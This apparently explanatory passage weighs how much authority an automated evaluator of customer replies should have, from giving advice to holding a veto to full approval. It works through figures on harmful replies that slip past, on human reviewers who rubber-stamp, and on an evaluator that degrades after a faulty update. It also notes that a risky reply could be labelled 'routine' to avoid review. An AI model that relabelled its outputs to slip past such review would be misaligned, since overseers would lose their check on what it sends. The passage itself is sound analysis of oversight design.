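Advice is best when the person knows things the evaluator does not and most of the evaluator's warnings are mistaken. Suppose the person reads flagged replies more carefully, catches 90% of the harmful ones among them, and sends all the good ones. Then 3.2 harmful replies go out, compared with 1.6 under a veto, but the veto would also block 20 good ones. Advice is therefore better unless the harm from one harmful reply outweighs the benefit of more than 12 good ones. This assumes that people heed the advice. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians mostly reordered the drug despite the pharmacists' phone warnings.

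The case for a veto is strongest when an output could do serious damage, nobody suffers much from waiting, and the approver reads what the evaluator passes. A change to a bank's payment software fits this description, because the old version usually keeps working while a programmer reviews the new one.

Letting the evaluator approve a narrow class of replies can be safer than giving it only a veto if the person has too much to read. Suppose half of the replies are routine, such as answers about opening hours, and contain only two of the 20 harmful ones. If the evaluator can send routine replies on its own, it sends 0.4 harmful ones, and the person has 476 replies to read instead of 964. If the lighter load raises the person's catch rate from 10% to 40%, they let through 2.2 of the other harmful replies, for a total of 2.6, compared with 3.6 when the evaluator has only a veto. Even if the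 person's catch rate stays at 10%, the total rises by less than 0.1. The company has to define "routine" correctly and stop anyone from labelling a risky reply as routine to avoid review.

Giving the evaluator full approval authority makes most sense when human review has become a formality. A person who approves everything adds delay but no safety, and customers may wrongly believe that somebody has checked the replies. It also suits decisions where a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong approval, which is why CMS wants automatic approvals in WISeR. But the evaluator's approval should replace the person's. If either approval is enough and their mistakes are independent, 10.4 harmful replies go out, more than either would let through alone.

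The main risk of full approval is that nobody else checks the replies if the evaluator gets worse. Suppose a faulty update reduces its catch rate from 80% to 20%. With full approval, the number of harmful replies sent rises from 4 to 16. With a veto and an attentive person, it rises from 1.6 to 6.4, and the person may notice that far more harmful replies than usual are reaching them.
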